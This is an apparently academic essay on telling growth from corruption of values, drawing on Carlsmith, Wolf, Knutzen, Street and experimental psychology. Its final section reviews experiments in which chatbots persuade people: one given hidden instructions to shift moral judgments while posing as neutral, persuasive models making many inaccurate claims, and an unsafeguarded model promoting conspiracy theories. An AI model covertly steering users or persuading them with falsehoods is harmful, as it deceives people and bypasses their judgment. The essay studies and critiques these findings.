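Even if everyone agreed that full information was the right standard, it might not lead to a single result. Suppose Ines will read the egoist novel and spend a year caring for her dying father. If she reads the novel first, she spends the year thinking she has fallen into a trap that cleverer people avoid, and comes out a firmer egoist. If she cares for her father first, the novel strikes her as the work of someone who has never looked after anybody. She has the same facts and experiences in either case, but ends up with opposite values depending on their order. Rereading the novel won't make the two versions of her agree, because each will read it in light of what she now values.

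The values you end up with can depend on the order in which you learn and experience things, which is called path-dependence. Carlsmith points out that it is common in ordinary life. You might meet someone who loves the Stoics, move to Delaware to be with her, and then start spending time with her libertarian friends. Just ten books can be read in more than 3.6 million different orders. Many of these will make no difference, but an idealised self who knows everything has a great many opportunities for its values to develop differently.

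Railton noticed the risk. He suggests working out what Lonnie-Plus would want by changing Lonnie's beliefs a little at a time, because we often know how one new fact would affect someone's desires. This works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter in the end, which he calls a big "if". He also hopes that people with exactly the same beliefs would have much the same desires. The two versions of Ines would be a counterexample, unless their different values count as different beliefs about what is good. If they do, we couldn't specify her full set of beliefs without first deciding which values she should have.

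Path-dependence weakens the proposal most in the cases where Lena needs its help. If one idealised Lena is grateful for the commune and another is appalled, only because they learned things in a different order, neither can settle whether the commune corrupted the real Lena.

### Letting the person choose the procedure

We might instead let people decide how to idealise themselves. Yudkowsky's proposal does this in part, since he wants to extrapolate people's wishes as they would wish. Letting people decide seems respectful, and it explains why one person's idealised self should be calm while another's should be passionate.

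One problem is that people are often as divided about procedures as they are about values. Telling a committee to use the best voting method won't help if its members disagree about which method is best. It is also unclear why preferences about procedures should overrule all the others. Carlsmith's Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't want this. If we say that the ideal Harriet is no longer cruel, we give her wish the kind of automatic authority that Friedman questioned in the case of the restless wife.

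The most serious problem is that people could then never be mistaken about the procedure itself. Someone might choose one that begins with staring at the hypnotic pixels. Someone else might choose to settle her beliefs early and never learn anything that would disturb them. The person as she is now makes the choice, so if Elsa thinks that only the cult's drugs can make a person appreciate jazz, her ideal self will take them.

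### Procedures that approve of themselves

It would be circular to reply that Elsa wouldn't choose that procedure if she were better informed. That reply appeals to her idealised attitudes, and we have to choose a procedure before we can find out what those are.

We could at least ask whether someone who went through a procedure would then choose it. Carlsmith replies that this test is far too easy to pass. If brainwashers can make you care only about paperclips, they can also make you believe that brainwashing showed you what really matters. Someone's approval of a procedure they have gone through therefore proves little, like Elsa's approval of her own conversion.

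There is also no obvious point at which to stop idealising the person's actual attitudes. Suppose someone defines your true values as whatever ten copies of you would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking each step. The definition gives no reason to choose ten copies over a hundred, or a thousand years over a billion. The checkers could also make mistakes, so there is always a reason to add another layer of checking. Frankfurt's theory faces a similar regress, but of higher-order desires rather than imaginary judges.

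You could instead imagine yourself slightly better informed, let that person choose the next improvement, and continue. This avoids handing everything over at once to a being vastly more intelligent than you. But Lena approved every step of her path into the commune, and a series of idealised Lenas could drift in the same way.

### Perhaps they would all agree

Supporters of the proposal can hope that the procedures converge. If Ines ends up with the same values whatever order she reads and experiences things in, and if calm and passionate versions of her eventually agree, it won't matter which version we ask. Carlsmith accepts that this might happen, but no one has been able to check. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes a lack of convergence as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's.

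If your idealised selves all converged on the same values, much of the criterion would survive. We would still have to exclude brainwashing, because brainwashers could make their victims disagree with everyone else. But a rough exclusion might be enough. If we had to exclude only drugs and blows to the head, and could allow every novel and every argument, we wouldn't need to decide the hard cases in advance. Carlsmith raises the further worry that some idea might be so infectious that it would take over every version of you on the way to full information. Your idealised selves would then agree, but their agreement would show only that the idea had taken over all of them.

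### Putting up with disagreement

Alternatively, we could accept that the answer is sometimes indeterminate. Some men are plainly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how much hair a man must lose to be bald. Similarly, Carlsmith doubts that many of his idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, however much they disagreed about other things. If nearly all of them reject something, it may be a mistake for him to pursue it.

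Yudkowsky's proposal also tolerates disagreement. He says that if several endpoints are each best by their own standards, any of them will do, as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* limits the method to matters on which most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree. For example, nearly everyone might object to being turned into paperclips without agreeing on the best pizza topping. Yudkowsky would give a distant future self more power to warn people against something than to make them pursue something they can't understand.

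This would leave a criterion that can identify the worst changes as corruption but can't settle many others. If 97 out of 100 idealised versions of Elsa were horrified by the cult's methods, that would count fairly clearly against those methods. If 55 out of 100 versions of you preferred altruism to egoism, it would be hard to say that the novel had corrupted you. The numbers would also depend on which versions we counted. Including more versions who read the novel early could lower the 55 to 45.

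The crazy88 post suggests that an extrapolated self might be useful even if it can't define what someone values. It might be a fairly reliable way of finding out, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. But it can be mistaken about what Lena values only if something else determines what she values. That would be the real criterion, and we would need to know what it is before we could tell how reliable the method was.

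### Advisers who can be ignored

Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their idealised selves as advisers. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self and whatever in him had led to it. On this view, people partly create their values by choosing which advisers to trust, and no fact about their hypothetical selves settles that choice.

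This may be a good way to live with an unfinished set of values, but it doesn't help detect corruption. After a year at the commune, Lena might choose to trust only the versions of herself who stayed. If such choices create her values, there is no mistake for her sister to point out. This is no objection to Carlsmith, since he wasn't offering a test for corruption.

Idealisation is still useful when the imagined person differs only slightly from the real one. Yudkowsky says that in everyday life, people shouldn't claim to know what a friend really wants unless the friend would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering. Lena's sister could tell her that the leader had planned the whole year before inviting her to dinner. If Lena says she would never have gone had she known, they have learned something about the change without imagining a perfect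 Lena. If the news doesn't trouble Lena, her sister may still believe that it would trouble a wiser Lena, but the sister would be relying on her own idea of wisdom.

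## Can growth be told from corruption without knowing which values are correct?

Lena's sister can't say that the commune made Lena's values worse without relying on some view about which values are good, and the commune has its own view. DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, describe a similar disagreement about Ernest, a minister in New York in the 1880s. Thanks to a radical aunt, he once read a feminist book and began to sympathise with it, but his teachers at the seminary chastised him and others in his community sided with them. He now preaches that votes for women would subvert God's plan. His aunt blames his upbringing, while his teachers would presumably say that he has matured.

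In this section, corruption means a change that damages someone's values, unless noted otherwise. Any criterion for it faces a dilemma. If the criterion includes a standard of correct values, such as that women and men deserve an equal say in politics, it gives a clear answer about Ernest, but only people who already accept the standard can use it. If it includes no such standard, his aunt and his teachers can both use it, but it may not explain why one process improves people's values and another spoils them. If his aunt had shamed Ernest into supporting women's suffrage, she would have used much the same method as the seminary but left him with better values.

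### The case for a standard

Susan Wolf thinks we need a standard of correct values to tell growth from corruption. In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), she argues that people are free and responsible only if they can recognise what she calls the True and the Good and act accordingly. Her best-known example, from an earlier paper, is JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo spends his childhood at his father's side, admires him, and grows up to have people tortured on a whim. He is content with his values when he thinks about them, so on Frankfurt's account they are his own. Wolf thinks he isn't responsible for what he does, because his upbringing has left him unable to see what is wrong with it.

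For changes in values, this suggests that an education corrupts people if it damages their ability to see what matters, and improves them if it strengthens that ability. That would explain what was wrong with JoJo's upbringing, even though most children copy their parents to some extent.

Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, similarly argues that autonomy requires an ability to appreciate and respond to the real reasons that bear on one's choices. He calls an account "formal" if it puts no limits on what an autonomous person can choose and doesn't require her to be in touch with genuine values. Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts are formal in this sense, so they omit the requirement Knutzen defends.

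One of Knutzen's arguments concerns the respect people give to autonomous choices. Most people think it is wrong to stop an adult from climbing a dangerous mountain, but not wrong to stop a child. Suppose you meet an unusually mature seven-year-old who wants to do something dangerous. You might learn that her outlook on life is settled and genuinely her own, or that she appreciates the reasons for and against doing it. Knutzen expects you to agree that the second fact would be a better reason not to interfere. He compares people who lack this appreciation to someone throwing darts blindfolded, who deserves little credit or blame for where the darts land.

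Knutzen also argues that if ignorance of facts reduces autonomy, ignorance of values should too. A woman who smokes without knowing that it is dangerous is less autonomous in smoking than one who knows the risks. Another smoker might know all the medical facts but have no idea that her health gives her any reason to stop. Knutzen thinks she is just as ignorant as the first woman, and that defenders of formal accounts need to explain why only the first woman's ignorance makes her less autonomous.

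Knutzen discusses an example of Michael McKenna's that suggests an explanation. Tal wants to help his sick friend Daphne, but gives her poison from a mislabelled container. McKenna thinks Tal still acts autonomously. Knutzen replies that Tal's ignorance threatens his autonomy, because Tal cares about Daphne and not merely about trying to help her. So Tal has failed at what he set out to do, whereas a man who values cruelty and acts cruelly has not. Factual mistakes tend to frustrate people's aims, while mistakes about values often determine what those aims are, and this difference doesn't seem arbitrary. Knutzen could reply that most people want to live well, and not just in the way they currently think best, so mistaken values frustrate them too. That is probably true of many people, but a formal account can allow for it, because the mistake still matters by frustrating an aim they have.

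### Bad values of one's own

Knutzen requires only the ability to respond to good reasons, so he accepts that people can make bad choices autonomously. Chuck, who tortured animals until he stopped feeling guilty, is a plausible example. His initial guilt suggests that he could still see what was wrong with the torture, so on a view like Knutzen's, the decision to harden himself could be his own, even though it made his values much worse. By the time his guilt had gone, he may have been as blind as JoJo. But it would be odd to say that his cruelty stopped being his own at that point, since he had made himself cruel.

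Manipulators can also improve someone's values, as they did with Mike, the nasty little boy they made kind while he slept. So even a complete list of the correct values wouldn't be enough to tell which changes were people's own.

Christman objects to requirements like Wolf's and Knutzen's on political grounds. As Knutzen reports the objection, such requirements seem to imply that a person's protection against interference should depend on how competent she is, and to invite governments to steer people towards the true and the good. Knutzen replies that everyone above a fairly low threshold of competence can have the same right to make bad choices, and that officials may have moral reasons not to look into how far above it anyone is. He adds that what autonomy is and who may promote it are separate questions.

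These replies seem reasonable as a defence of people's right to make bad choices, but they help less in deciding whether a change of values was growth or corruption. Suppose people in 1880s New York could have asked a court to reverse the effects of a corrupting education. Ernest's aunt could have brought a case against the seminary, but it seems more likely that his teachers would have won a case against her.

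### The loving father and the deadbeat dad

People may use a standard of correct values without noticing, even when they are only trying to judge whether a change is someone's own. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found evidence of this. In their first study, 130 people read about men whose behavior had changed, such as a deadbeat father who had become a loving one, or the reverse. Participants decided whether each change came from the man's "true self" (the deepest and most essential part of him), his "surface self" (what he had learned from society or others), or neither. They were more likely to choose the true self when the man had changed for the better.

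The second study, with 201 people, used changes that liberals and conservatives tend to judge differently, such as an atheist becoming religious. Each group was more likely to see someone's true self emerging in changes that fitted its own politics.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. Of the participants who read about someone overcoming alcoholism, 65 per cent attributed the change to the true self, compared with 35 per cent of those who read about someone becoming an alcoholic. Each participant read about four good changes, four bad ones and four neutral ones, such as switching to a different kind of computer. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the good changes to the true self, 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones.

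For the political changes, participants rated on a nine-point scale how far they agreed that the person's true self had emerged. These were the average ratings:

| Participants | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The effect size (partial eta squared) for whether a change was good or bad was about half to two thirds as large as in the original study. The political effect was much larger than before, at 0.35 compared with 0.04. But for four of the eight bad changes, more participants chose the true self than the surface self.

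It's not very surprising that the direction of a change mattered so much in these studies, because participants had little else to go on. The stories described what a person was like before and after the change, but not how it came about.

In one experiment from *Addiction, Identity, Morality* (Earp, Skorburg and colleagues, 2019), 636 participants read about Jim, whose medication changed his moral character. In different versions, he became a better or a worse person, and he either had or hadn't wanted that change beforehand. Participants then rated how far he had moved from his true self, with higher numbers meaning further. The average rating was 55 when he became better and 81 when he became worse. It was 59 when he had wanted the change and 74 when he hadn't. The effect size for the direction of the change was three times that for Jim's wishes, though the researchers had planned to analyse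 only a different rating and treated this result as exploratory.

They designed the experiment to test Frankfurt's idea that people's real selves lie in what they endorse. Because Jim formed his wish before the drug changed him, the experiment is at least as good a test of approval in advance. Jim's wishes affected participants' judgments, so both criteria seem to capture something that ordinary people care about. But when Jim got the character he had wanted, participants thought he had moved further from his true self if that character was bad than if it was good.

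An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 576 people, varied whether Jim took medicine or an illegal recreational drug. This made little difference to how far from his true self participants placed him, but they placed him much further away when the drug made him a bad person than when it made him a good one. On a bypassing view, a drug that makes someone kind without engaging his judgment threatens his ownership of his values just as much as one that makes him cruel.

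### What this means for the criteria

None of these findings refutes a philosophical criterion. Philosophers want to know what makes a change someone's own, and a good answer might correct ordinary judgments instead of matching them. A change can also be a person's own without revealing a true self, as with Daniel's love of jazz. Someone who agrees with Wolf might say the participants were partly right, because people who come to see what matters are using an ability that people who lose sight of it have lost. But the two sides in the political study can't both be right. If becoming religious is a case of seeing what matters, the liberals underrated it, and if it isn't, the conservatives overrated it.

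The findings are a bigger problem for the evidence that philosophers use, much of which consists of reactions to cases like that of Sally, who changed overnight from a kind person into a killer. Someone who says that Sally's new values can't be her own may simply be reacting to how horrible they are. A good check is to reverse the direction of the change and see whether the judgment stays the same. It does in Mike's case, because his kindness still seems to come from the manipulators. It also holds when the new value is harmless, like Elsa's love of jazz. So the judgment that people don't own values others implant in them overnight looks fairly safe. We should be more suspicious of a criterion supported only by cases of people changing for the worse.

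The same check works outside philosophy. Lena's sister could ask herself how she would feel if Lena had joined a medical charity the sister admired, then given up her job and savings and stopped answering the phone. If she would be delighted, she mostly objects to what Lena now values. If the unanswered calls would still worry her, part of her objection is to how the change happened.

### Judging a method by its record

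We might avoid the dilemma by judging a process by how well it does elsewhere. If a thermometer is usually wrong, we shouldn't trust it today, even if we don't know today's temperature. DiPaolo and Simpson apply this idea to indoctrination, which they identify by its methods. They list five that seem typical:

- Teachers discourage pupils from asking critical questions.
- They present accepting the doctrine as a matter of loyalty to the group.
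- They teach pupils to trust people who accept it and distrust people who don't.
- They train pupils to feel proud of accepting it and ashamed or afraid of rejecting it.
- They repeat it far more often than normal teaching requires.

None of the five methods is necessary for indoctrination, which comes in degrees. A child in a closed religious community may experience all five, while a graduate student surrounded by like-minded scholars may experience a few of them mildly. A parent who sternly tells a toddler not to touch the stove isn't indoctrinating her in the relevant sense, because the toddler can't yet understand the reasons and the warning won't stop her from understanding them later.

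DiPaolo and Simpson argue that indoctrination, as people actually practise it, is "anti-reliable", meaning it produces more false beliefs than true ones. You can accept this without knowing which religion or political doctrine is correct. A Christian may think indoctrination mostly produces Jews, Muslims and atheists, and so mostly produces false beliefs. An atheist will agree that it mostly produces false beliefs, though she will count different beliefs as false.

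Suppose ten sects use these methods on equal numbers of children and teach ten incompatible doctrines. At most one doctrine is true, so at least 90 per cent of the children end up with a false one. A woman who discovers that she grew up in one of these sects therefore has a reason to become less confident in its doctrine, whichever sect it was. DiPaolo and Simpson compare her to someone who believes a headline and then learns that it came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

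This argument is appealing because it relies only on people's standards conflicting and doesn't require us to choose between them. It also gives Ernest's aunt a reply that doesn't assume she is right about women's suffrage. She can point out that his teachers discouraged his questions and his community rewarded him for agreeing, and he can recognise that these methods usually mislead people.

Careful thought also leads people to incompatible conclusions. If ten philosophers reflect for years and arrive at ten incompatible theories of the good life, at least nine of them are wrong. So disagreement alone can't show that indoctrination is worse than reflection. But reflection has a much better record on questions where people can check the answers, such as whether a bridge will hold. It also gives people a chance to notice their mistakes, whereas punishing questions tends to preserve mistakes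 about any subject.

The argument also works only for values that compete. If one cult makes its members love jazz and another makes them love Handel, neither group has to be mistaken, since both kinds of music may be worth loving. The number of such cults therefore doesn't show that their methods usually produce mistaken values. The argument could apply if each cult taught that its own music was the highest human achievement, because at most one of them could be right about that.

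A method's reliability on other subjects may also not carry over to values. Paul, the hunter who joined a commune, came to revere deer after months of little sleep. Exhausted people make more mistakes in arithmetic, which is some reason to distrust his conclusion. But grieving people probably make more mistakes in arithmetic too, and the man whose wife died may have been right that he had spent too many evenings at the office. We need some idea of what it takes to see that something matters before we can decide which failures on other subjects are relevant.

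The argument is most useful for deciding when to re-examine a belief. DiPaolo and Simpson suggest asking relatives and old teachers what your education was like, comparing it with other people's, and spending time away from the community you grew up in. You can do all of this without knowing in advance which of your beliefs you will keep. But you can lose confidence in an old view without finding a better one, so Ernest would still have to think about whether women should vote.

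### What a reliable process would have to get right

Philosophers disagree about whether values can be correct in the way a thermometer reading can. Realists think they can, because on their view some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them. A process of value change is then reliable if it tends to lead people to value what is in fact good. This is the simplest account of the difference between growth and corruption, but realists have no independent way to check whether people's values are correct. They can only start from judgments they find hard to doubt, such as that torturing people for fun is bad, and distrust processes that regularly lead people to reject those judgments.

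In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street argues that realists have a deeper problem, because natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. If this influence had nothing to do with independent truths about value, people's values could be anywhere near correct only by a remarkable coincidence. Realists could reply that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise those truths, but Street thinks it is simpler to say that people value looking after their children, for example, because parents who did so left more descendants. If she is right, realists can't easily claim that even an ideal upbringing is reliable, because it has to work with attitudes that were selected for their effect on reproduction.

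Street, a constructivist, holds that what is valuable for you is whatever follows from your own evaluative standpoint together with the ordinary facts. On this view, a process is reliable if it helps you work out what your other values already commit you to. If Marta already thought it wrong to let a dog die slowly, her colleague helped her in this way when he pointed out that deer feel pain much as dogs do.

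This makes it possible to judge small changes without an independent standard, because most of a person's standpoint stays the same. But if someone's whole standpoint changes, what is valuable for her changes too. The change in Sally was a disaster by the standpoint she had before the psychologists came and a great improvement by the one she had the next morning. Constructivism gives no reason to prefer either standpoint. Street also accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who valued torturing people above everything else, would have reason to torture them. So if Chuck's cruelty is consistent enough with everything else he cares about, a constructivist of Street's kind can't say that he has overlooked something valuable, though she can still condemn him from her own standpoint.

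Expressivists think that when people call something good, they express an attitude such as approval rather than describe a fact about value. On this view, calling an upbringing reliable partly expresses approval of the sorts of values it tends to produce. This fits the true-self experiments well, since an expressivist would expect liberals and conservatives to disagree about which changes were improvements. An expressivist can still disapprove of forming values in ignorance or under threat, so she can object to a seminary that keeps its students ignorant or threatens them, even when she likes its conclusions.

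An expressivist has more trouble explaining how her own deepest values could be wrong. Simon Blackburn suggests that when she worries that they are, she is worrying that she would change her mind if her outlook improved. But she judges what counts as an improvement by the outlook she has now. Andy Egan objects that, on this account, she can say that other people's values might be wrong in ways that no improvement they would accept could correct, but she can't say the same of her own. If Egan is right, Elsa can worry that she has misjudged a particular record, but after a thorough enough conversion she can't make sense of the worry that her devotion to jazz is fundamentally mistaken.

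The first horn of the dilemma is therefore less of a problem than it seemed. On all three views, people have to rely on some of their values to judge a change in others, but they don't need a complete list of correct ones. Someone can be sure that JoJo's upbringing was corrupting and still not know whether Brenda's conversion at the Vatican was an improvement.

### Mine and better

It is sometimes possible to tell whether a value is someone's own without deciding whether it is a good one. *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) gives the example of an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who needs a blood transfusion that she would refuse if she were awake. Her doctors have strong reasons to respect her wishes if her faith is sincere, and much weaker ones if somebody drugged or brainwashed her into it. They can see the difference without deciding whether God forbids transfusions.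 Knutzen accepts that formal accounts may be able to explain this difference, but denies that they can explain the kind of autonomy that protects people from paternalism. He treats whether people's values are their own as less important than whether they can pursue what genuinely matters. Even if he is right about that, the two questions can have different answers.

Responsiveness to reasons is the hardest criterion to apply without judging which values are correct, because it may seem to require a view about which reasons are genuine. But Paul, who relies on his leader's bare word, would have gone hunting if the leader had told him to, and he can't point to anything the leader knows about deer that other people don't. Even somebody who thinks that deer don't matter at all can see that Paul has little basis for his view. Similarly, a keen hunter can see that Marta's change of heart follows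 from what she thinks about dogs, even if he thinks she is wrong about dogs too.

This still relies on norms about evidence and consistency, and a devout enough follower might reject those too. It also doesn't cover people whose reasons make sense only to those who share their values. Suppose Marta had given up hunting because she came to see deer as beautiful, and this didn't follow from any related view she held. A hunter who saw no beauty in deer might think her change was a whim. He could ask whether she notices differences between one animal and another, or whether anything would change her mind, but her answers might not impress him. People who disagree about what is valuable will then find it hard to agree on whether she is responding to anything at all.

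Whether a change is an improvement is a separate question. A person can improve by her own standards if she corrects a factual mistake or resolves a conflict between her values, and other people can often confirm this without sharing those values. But becoming more consistent can also make a person worse. A man who is cruel to foreigners and kind to his neighbours could become more consistent by being cruel to everybody, and explaining why he shouldn't requires a view about cruelty.

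Ernest's aunt therefore has two complaints about the seminary. The first is that his teachers shamed him out of his sympathy for the feminist book instead of answering the book's arguments. An honest teacher could admit this and still oppose women's suffrage. The second is that they left him with worse views than he had before. To convince the teachers of that, she would have to convince them that women should have the vote.

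## What do experiments show about AI systems changing people's values?

Ernest's teachers had years and the support of a whole community to change his mind about women's suffrage. Researchers now run experiments in which a chatbot tries to change someone's mind in a few minutes. These experiments mostly measure something other than values, though researchers sometimes describe the results as changes in values.

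Some experiments measure factual beliefs, such as whether someone thinks the moon landing was fake. Others measure political attitudes, such as how strongly someone supports a policy, or moral judgments about particular acts. Any of these can change while a person's values, in the thin sense, stay the same. Suppose a chatbot convinces a woman that a rent cap would lead to more homes, and she starts to support the cap. Her new belief changed her attitude, but she may care about housing as much as before.

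The best-known early experiment measured changes in beliefs rather than values. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that talking with a chatbot made people less confident in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still there two months later.

### A chatbot with a hidden aim

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to measuring a change in values. Fifty-three young adults at the University of Hong Kong read about eight events, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. They rated each event from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the event again.

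For four of the events, the chatbot discussed the event and had secret instructions to shift the rating. If the participant had given a rating above 5, it argued for leniency, and if the rating was below 5, it argued for a stricter view. At exactly 5 it chose a direction at random. For the other four events, a neutral chatbot chatted about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Forty-seven participants rated all the events again about two weeks later. These are the average ratings of the 26 who came back and had experienced pushes in both directions:

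| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

All 47 had been pushed towards leniency, and their average rating fell from 7.48 before the conversation to 6.98 just after it and 6.81 two weeks later. Teng and colleagues write in their abstract that the effects grew over the two weeks, but the final ratings did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation.

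The standardised effect sizes, which divide a change by the spread of the ratings, are also confusing, so the raw averages are a safer guide. The largest effect size is 2.069 in the abstract but 2.269 in the text. Dividing by the pooled spread of the two sets of ratings, a common method, gives about 0.95 for the stricter push at both times.

A more serious problem is that nearly all the pushes were towards the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme rating one day tend to give a less extreme one later, even if nobody tries to persuade them. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at high and low ratings of the events that nobody had discussed. These ratings hardly moved during the session, so this tendency probably doesn't explain the immediate shift. But two weeks later the high ratings had fallen too, so it may explain part of the lasting shift.

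Thinking about an event for five minutes might also make people's judgments more moderate. The neutral chatbot never mentioned the events, so the experiment can't separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of discussion. A chatbot that discussed the manager without trying to change the rating would have made a better comparison.

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants were unaware of the influence. This is weak evidence, because you can notice that a friend is trying to persuade you and still like her just as much. The researchers also did not ask participants whether the chatbot had been steering them.

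It is also doubtful that anyone's values changed. A participant might judge the manager less harshly after considering the pressure his family put on him, and still value fairness as much as before. If she now cared less about fairness, we would expect her other judgments to change too. Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, and those ratings showed no consistent change.

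The chatbot's methods were fairly respectable. It was told to be polite and avoid coercion. To make people stricter, it was to raise real moral considerations such as foreseeable harm and overlooked alternatives, and to make them more lenient, others such as a person's motives and the chance of putting matters right. In this it resembled the colleague who wanted Marta's hunting lease and chose true, relevant arguments because of where they would lead her. Marta could tell that he was arguing against hunting, so she knew to look for arguments on the other side, but the chatbot was told to act as a neutral coach and never reveal which way it was steering people.

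### Political opinions that move and mostly move back

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement out of 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across conditions, the conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the AI's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points. When they contacted some participants again a month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

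*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. AI shifted people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters matched the AI only after coaching, and only when it had to write messages as short as theirs and at the same speed.

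The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

People usually hold their values for more than a few weeks, so someone who briefly agrees slightly more with a policy probably hasn't changed what she cares about. But lasting longer doesn't make a change more her own. Elsa's love of jazz might last for the rest of her life, while Daniel might forget a good argument by the following month. The human persuaders' effects faded at least as much as the AI's, so fading doesn't show that the AI's influence was especially false.

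### Agreeing and acting

Values also involve motivation, so it matters whether AI changes what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second.

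The versions of the AI that changed people's attitudes most weren't the ones that got most people to sign. Across the 15 conditions in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second, giving facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. (These correlations compare conditions, so they don't tell us whether the same individuals changed in both ways.)

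Further analysis suggested that attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, whereas signing increased mostly among people who already did. The new signers were therefore often acting on a value they already had rather than a new one, like Bernard, who already thought he should give more to charity but needed prompting to do it.

The contest with the canvassers included a similar test. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised the share they gave by 21.3 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for the canvassers. When participants could donate from another bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. If the AI had led many people to care more about the charity, we might have expected some of the increase to last.

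### Many claims, not all of them true

On most accounts that require responsiveness to reasons, it matters how the AI changed people's minds. In the 2025 study, telling the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best, making it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to reframe an issue in moral terms worked less well than that simple instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point. These results are somewhat reassuring because they suggest that the AI wasn't relying mainly on exploiting each person's particular weaknesses.

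But greater persuasion came with lower accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62 per cent of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims, since telling another model to invent evidence didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

The people in the contest with experts were bad at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they suspected the other party of lying or making things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A change of mind based on a false claim could still be the person's own, though badly informed, as Marta's would be if her colleague hid the figures on starving deer.

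A different worry is that the AI may persuade people partly by the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when it had to write like a human. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several explanations for why more claims persuade more. People may weigh each claim, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one that matters to them. In both cases, they are responding to reasons. But they may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, and then much of the claims' content hardly matters. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

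### Up or down from the same starting point

Carlsmith's test counts against a method if it would have persuaded someone of anything. Teng and colleagues say that their chatbot moved the same people in both directions, but it did so on different events, and each person's first rating determined the direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this much better in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Across four experiments, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it.

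In the first experiment, which used a model without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard model had similar effects. So the same method worked about equally well in both directions, although very large changes were more common when the AI argued against the theory.

When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to defend. The rule made the result depend more on the truth, but the model could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

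A rule that would do the same for values is harder to identify. An instruction to make only true claims would have allowed almost everything Teng and colleagues told their chatbot to raise, in either direction. Anyone judging a moral conversation would have to decide which considerations deserve more weight, and people with different values will disagree about that.

Costello and colleagues also tested whether the new beliefs could be corrected. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory in the first experiment, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This suggests that people were still open to correction after the first conversation. But Paul, who goes hunting as soon as his leader approves, would also do well on this test. The researchers would also have to give some participants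 a bad correction to tell whether people were responding to the reasons or just agreeing with whoever spoke last.

### When people know about the influence

On Colburn's account, a preference is inauthentic if its explanation would stop working once the person knew about it. So it matters whether people still change when they know they are being influenced. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had over 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters moved almost four points out of 100 towards Trump after talking to a chatbot that supported him, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to one that supported her. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the changes in their attitudes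 didn't depend on a hidden aim, though they might have depended on false claims.

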